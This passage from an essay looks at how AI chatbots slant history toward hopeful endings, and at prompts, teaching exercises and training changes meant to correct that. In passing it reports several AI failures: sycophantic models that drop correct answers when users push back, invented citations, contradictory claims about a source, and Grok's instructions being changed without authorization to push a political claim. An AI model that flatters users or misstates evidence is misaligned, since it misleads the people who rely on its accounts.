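In at least one well-known case, a general instruction distorted history. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures that showed German soldiers from 1943 and America's founders as people of several races. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The aim made sense for a request such as "a doctor", and Google hadn't meant it to change historical scenes. Trump cited this kind of failure in the order on AI. A guideline that asks for optimism with someone learning to draw could affect accounts of history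 in a similar way. The distortion would be harder to notice than the obvious error in the soldier pictures, because a hopeful ending may be true.

Instructions can also change a model's answers without any training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

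Researchers could test the effect of OpenAI's sentence about innovation by giving a model the October guideline as instructions, asking it to explain 40 events 20 times each, and then repeating the questions with only that sentence removed. Coders who didn't know which version of the instructions the model had received would mark each of the 1,600 answers as improvement, decline or mixed. They wouldn't need historians' accounts to measure the change, because the same historians' figure would be subtracted from both versions and cancel out. If single answers varied as much as in the earlier invented example, with a variance of 0.45, the difference between the two versions would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a shift of 0.1 toward improvement would be fairly clear.

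Even so, the experiment would measure the effect of showing a model the sentence just before it answers, and training on the sentence may have a different effect. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the sentence and one without, and ask both about the same events.

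## Ways to check and correct a slanted account

Only OpenAI could run that experiment, but anyone who reads a chatbot's account of an event can ask for a second one. Here is an invented answer to a question about the Triangle fire:

> On March 25, 1911, fire swept through the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York and killed 146 workers, most of them young immigrant women. A locked door blocked one of the exits. The tragedy shocked the public. The state set up a commission to investigate factories and passed more than thirty new labor laws within a few years. The fire became a turning point for workers' rights.

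The reader might then ask the chatbot to start in 1909, stop in 1914, and include what happened to the owners and the families:

> In 1909 Triangle's workers walked out, and the strike spread across the city's shirtwaist factories. Many employers settled with the union, but Triangle's owners, Max Blanck and Isaac Harris, refused to recognize it. In 1911 a fire killed 146 of their workers. A jury acquitted both men of manslaughter. In 1913 a court fined Blanck $20 for locking a factory door during working hours, and in 1914 the owners settled with 23 families for $75 per death. By then New York had passed new factory laws.

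The second account is no more definitive than the first, because it also depends on where it stops. If it ran to 1933, it could end with Frances Perkins, who had watched the fire from the street, becoming US secretary of labor. Comparing the two accounts shows the reader how much of the story's direction came from its dates. By contrast, an account of the eradication of smallpox would still describe a gain if its dates moved by twenty years.

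It also helps to ask who gained and who lost. Asking only who lost is riskier, because a model that tends to agree with its users will find losers in any event. An account that stops before the recovery will make any event look bleak, so it is mainly useful for showing what the original ending added. Readers can also repeat the question in another language they know. *Same question, different history* (2026) warns that a class in Lisbon that asks in Portuguese about a disputed invention may read about the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, while a class that asks in English may not.

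Asking a chatbot to name historians who disagree, and their books, gives the reader sources to look up. This check is essential because chatbots invent references. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) include a sample policy that forbids students to cite an AI-generated reference without checking the original. Asking for named historians is also safer than asking the chatbot to "challenge the mainstream Western narrative", a phrase that *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* used in its instructions for writing requests that pushed models toward distortions.

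Checking a primary source can settle a question when a chatbot gives conflicting answers. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. ChatGPT pointed to an entry about it in Goebbels's diary, and the entry was real. In a later session, ChatGPT said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book.

### Do such prompts work?

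In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) tested four instructions on one event, Vlad the Impaler's night attack in 1462 on the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. They gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles and asked for a summary. A separate instance of a language model scored the summaries for neutrality. A neutral summary had to report the disagreement and attribute each claim without taking a side.

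| Instruction | Neutrality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Summarize these sources | 0.47 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 |
| Preserve the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 |

With the plain request, the model often gave one side's version, for example on whether the attack had succeeded. All three longer instructions nearly solved this, so the exact wording may not matter much. The last instruction had an advantage in the scoring, though, because it asked for what the judge was counting. The researchers also supplied the conflicting claims, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the Triangle fire usually supplies none. And the test measured balance between two countries, not between gain and loss.

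The evidence on correcting hopeful plots is more discouraging. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a project that uses AI to transcribe the nineteenth-century registers of Havana's royal prison. When the team asked models to write biographies of the prisoners, the drafts followed a template of adversity, striving and redemption that "survived every attempt to prompt it away". The registers mostly record repeat offenses, transfers, fever and release without comment.

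This may be the closest anyone has come to directly observing redemptive accounts in models' historical writing, since the prisoners were real and the models had documents to use. But it is an informal observation without counts, and a template for one person's life may not apply to a strike or a famine. Sanjurjo also found that the models typically erred in transcription by omitting details, such as a second offense or a prisoner's death, and either omission would make a redemption easier to write.

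Students have had mixed results with rewording their questions to chatbots. *Piloting responsible and effective use of generative AI in undergraduate History Teaching* (Clayton, Altink and Wilson, 2025) describes a pilot at the University of York in which ten seminar groups put a question to Google's Gemini and then adjusted it. The adjustments took time and didn't necessarily improve the answers, which leaned toward great events, policies and individuals. *Prompting the Past* (Lajosi, Colsenet and colleagues), written by first-year students in Amsterdam and their teacher, reports that a chatbot gave the students more detail only when they asked for it specifically. One student noticed that the chatbot presented events as somehow inevitable.

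A reader may also need to know what is missing from an account in order to correct it. Waddington asked four leading models about good forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practices. When Waddington asked why, they apologized and supplied the missing material, but they explained the omission only after a second challenge. The explanation is less useful than the material, since a model's account of its own behavior is unreliable. A general question about who lost might have revealed the omission even to a reader who didn't know about it, though nobody has tested this.

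Challenging a chatbot's account can backfire, because models often abandon correct answers when a user pushes back. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the result depends partly on how much the model can write before it answers. Even a challenge that contains no new information can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason. Someone who doubts an account should therefore ask the chatbot to go through the evidence rather than just ask "Are you sure?"

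### What history teachers have tried

Many teachers have students criticize a chatbot's essay. In 2023 Charles West asked about 45 undergraduates at Edinburgh to generate a 500-word essay on the divorce of the ninth-century king Lothar and write a 1,500-word critique of it. *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom* (Moses and West, 2025), a post for the Historical Association, reports that the critiques were good overall but that many missed the essays' moral judgments. The essays repeatedly condemned trial by ordeal as superstitious and unfair, which makes the present look better by comparison, and students checking the essays line by line tended to overlook this.

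Julia Moses had eight master's students at Sheffield criticize chatbot answers each week. In the course survey, 20% of respondents found AI useful for learning directly about the past, and 80% found the exercise useful. In a class of eight, those percentages imply that only five students responded, with one finding AI useful for learning directly about the past and four finding the exercise useful.

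In an article for the American Historical Association (2023), Jonathan Jones describes how his students corrected a ChatGPT essay on Frederick Douglass that earned a D under his grading scheme. The essay gave Douglass's birth year as 1818, and the students added that, like many enslaved people, he didn't know his birth date for most of his life. Jones says participation was lively, but he doesn't report testing what the students learned.

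The Royal Historical Society's autumn 2026 series contains more proposals than results. Sanjurjo plans to have students generate a prisoner's biography and then critique it using the registers, which would directly target redemptive plots. Waddington runs a nine-week strand at Leeds in which students compare chatbot answers with scholarship and see how wording changes the answers. In the Society's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Arms Race in History Assessment* (2026), Miguel Hernández explains that Aberystwyth requires students to state how they used AI. The department lets them ask AI for comments on an essay's structure but advises against it, because the suggestions would probably flatten the argument. This advice is also sensible when correcting a slanted account, since a plot is mostly a matter of structure.

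Budd (2026), in *Generative AI and the Generous Historian*, thinks it is no longer reasonable to ask students to set AI aside, and wants historians to work with other departments to teach AI skills. By contrast, Hitchcock (2026), in *History is a human craft*, argues that historians in the classroom should usually refuse to let AI do the work.

None of these teachers measured whether students became better at noticing a slant. The Edinburgh result suggests they wouldn't improve automatically. A teacher could test this by giving students a new chatbot answer at the end of term and asking where else the story might have started or ended.

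### Changing the training

Prompts help only the readers who think to use them, so developers might try to correct the default answer. They could start by balancing the preference data. Where historians are evenly divided, they would collect pairs of equally accurate accounts with different endings and mark each ending as preferred half the time. This resembles the counterfactual examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues used against vague answers.

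Balanced pairs would train the reward model to score the two endings equally. In the formula for preference training, however, equal rewards leave the starting odds unchanged, so a model that began by ending 90% of its accounts hopefully would still do so. To bring that share down to 50% at a β of 0.1, the bleaker ending would have to be preferred in about 55.5% of the comparisons. If it were preferred in 60%, the hopeful share would fall to 13.5%. Real training is less exact than the formula, but the example shows how easily a correction could go too far.

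Shapira and colleagues propose a correction for sycophancy that keeps the model as close as possible to the normally trained one while preventing sycophancy from rising above its starting level. A similar rule for hopeful endings would stop preference training from increasing a model's bias toward them, but it would not remove any bias the model had already learned from textbooks.

Developers could also hire historians as raters. A historian would be more likely than most people to notice that an account of the Triangle fire omits the owners' acquittal. But historians who compare two answers at a time would have the same trouble as other raters in spotting the slant, because each hopeful ending may be acceptable by itself. Developers would do better to show them twenty answers to one question and ask whether the set reflects the range of views in the field. The historians should come from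 several schools of thought, or the model will learn the habits of one school.

A third possibility is to reward a model for stating disagreement. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this for everyday moral situations in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Their model listed several perspectives, and a smaller program matched each one with at most one entry in a reference list. The model received more reward for covering more of the list and for not repeating itself. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average coverage score was 16.6 with an ordinary request and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, the score was 46.7 even when the prompt didn't ask for several perspectives.

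For history, the reference list could contain historians' interpretations. But Fu and colleagues made sure every situation had at least five perspectives, so they never trained their model on a question with one good answer. A history model trained this way might present five perspectives even on whether smallpox vaccination saved lives. The reward also counts every perspective equally, so a view held by two historians would add as much as one held by two hundred.

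### When one bias replaces another

Suppressing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for long answers. They did four training runs without the penalty and four with each of two penalty sizes.

| Average result | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
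| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have concluded that the penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident.

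Butterfield thought abridgment made history more Whiggish. A model that shortens an account by dropping "probably" and "historians disagree" would make outcomes look more certain, even if nobody is trying to correct a slant.

A penalty on hopeful endings could have side effects. A model might drop the closing sentence about reform but call the factory owners of 1911 barbaric, which would still make the present look better by comparison. It might also become vaguer, for example by calling the fire "pivotal" without saying for what. These are guesses, since Lamparth and colleagues didn't study history, but reward models are known to favor some vague language.

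The researchers also prove that testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked. Even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, the same scores could follow from a successful correction, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection. This is because a trained model writes new answers, which may differ from those in the test. A reward model might show no preference between the test's endings for the Triangle fire and still favor a kind of ending that the test didn't include.

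Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction for length bias on a standard set of prompts and found that it overcorrected some reward models. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them did so more strongly than they had favored longer ones before. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

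### Correcting too far

A model trained to avoid hopeful endings could learn to describe every episode as decline. It would end every account of the Triangle fire with the $75 settlements, and it might focus its account of smallpox eradication on coercive vaccination campaigns. Readers who disliked the old slant might not notice the new one, since a grim account can seem more serious.

It could also learn false balance. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), this fault often comes from trying to avoid bias by presenting both sides, even when the question is one of fact. Creanga and colleagues also warn against it, though their best instruction told the model not to resolve disputes. *MODS* (2025), which describes a system for summarizing both sides of a debate, limits the system to questions with equally valid answers, because balancing a question such as whether the earth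 is flat would spread misinformation.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy have already produced this kind of overcorrection. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that making models defer less to users also made them less willing to accept a reliable source. The correlation between the two declines was 0.87 for leading commercial models and 0.90 for open ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the two behaviors rely on overlapping parts of the models it studied. A model trained to resist a student's opinion about enclosure might therefore also dismiss a parish record the student pasted in.

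*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes a useful check. The researchers took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, had a user tentatively suggest the right answer, and counted how often the models accepted it. With the study's method, three models accepted it between 64.8% and 79.6% of the time. Training models simply to distrust users made them reject true information.

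A check for history should similarly include events for which the model's account should not change. The table gives invented results for a settled gain, a settled loss and a disputed case. Each cell shows the percentage of accounts coded as improvement, decline and mixed, in that order.

| | Eradication of smallpox | Collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historians | 95 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 35 / 35 / 30 |
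| Model before correction | 98 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 60 / 30 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
| Good correction | 95 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 93 / 7 | 36 / 34 / 30 |
| Corrected into decline | 50 / 20 / 30 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 5 / 75 / 20 |
| Corrected into false balance | 30 / 5 / 65 | 5 / 30 / 65 | 10 / 10 / 80 |

The model with false balance would have an average slant of zero, so only its scores for individual events and its share of mixed accounts would reveal the problem. A test on enclosure alone would show the lean toward decline, but the slant score from that test would not reveal the false balance.

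Coders should read new answers from the corrected model and record whether each one condemns the past to make the present look good, how confident it sounds and how long it is. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a correction on at least two starting models from different families, since the same corrected reward model can work with one and overcorrect another.
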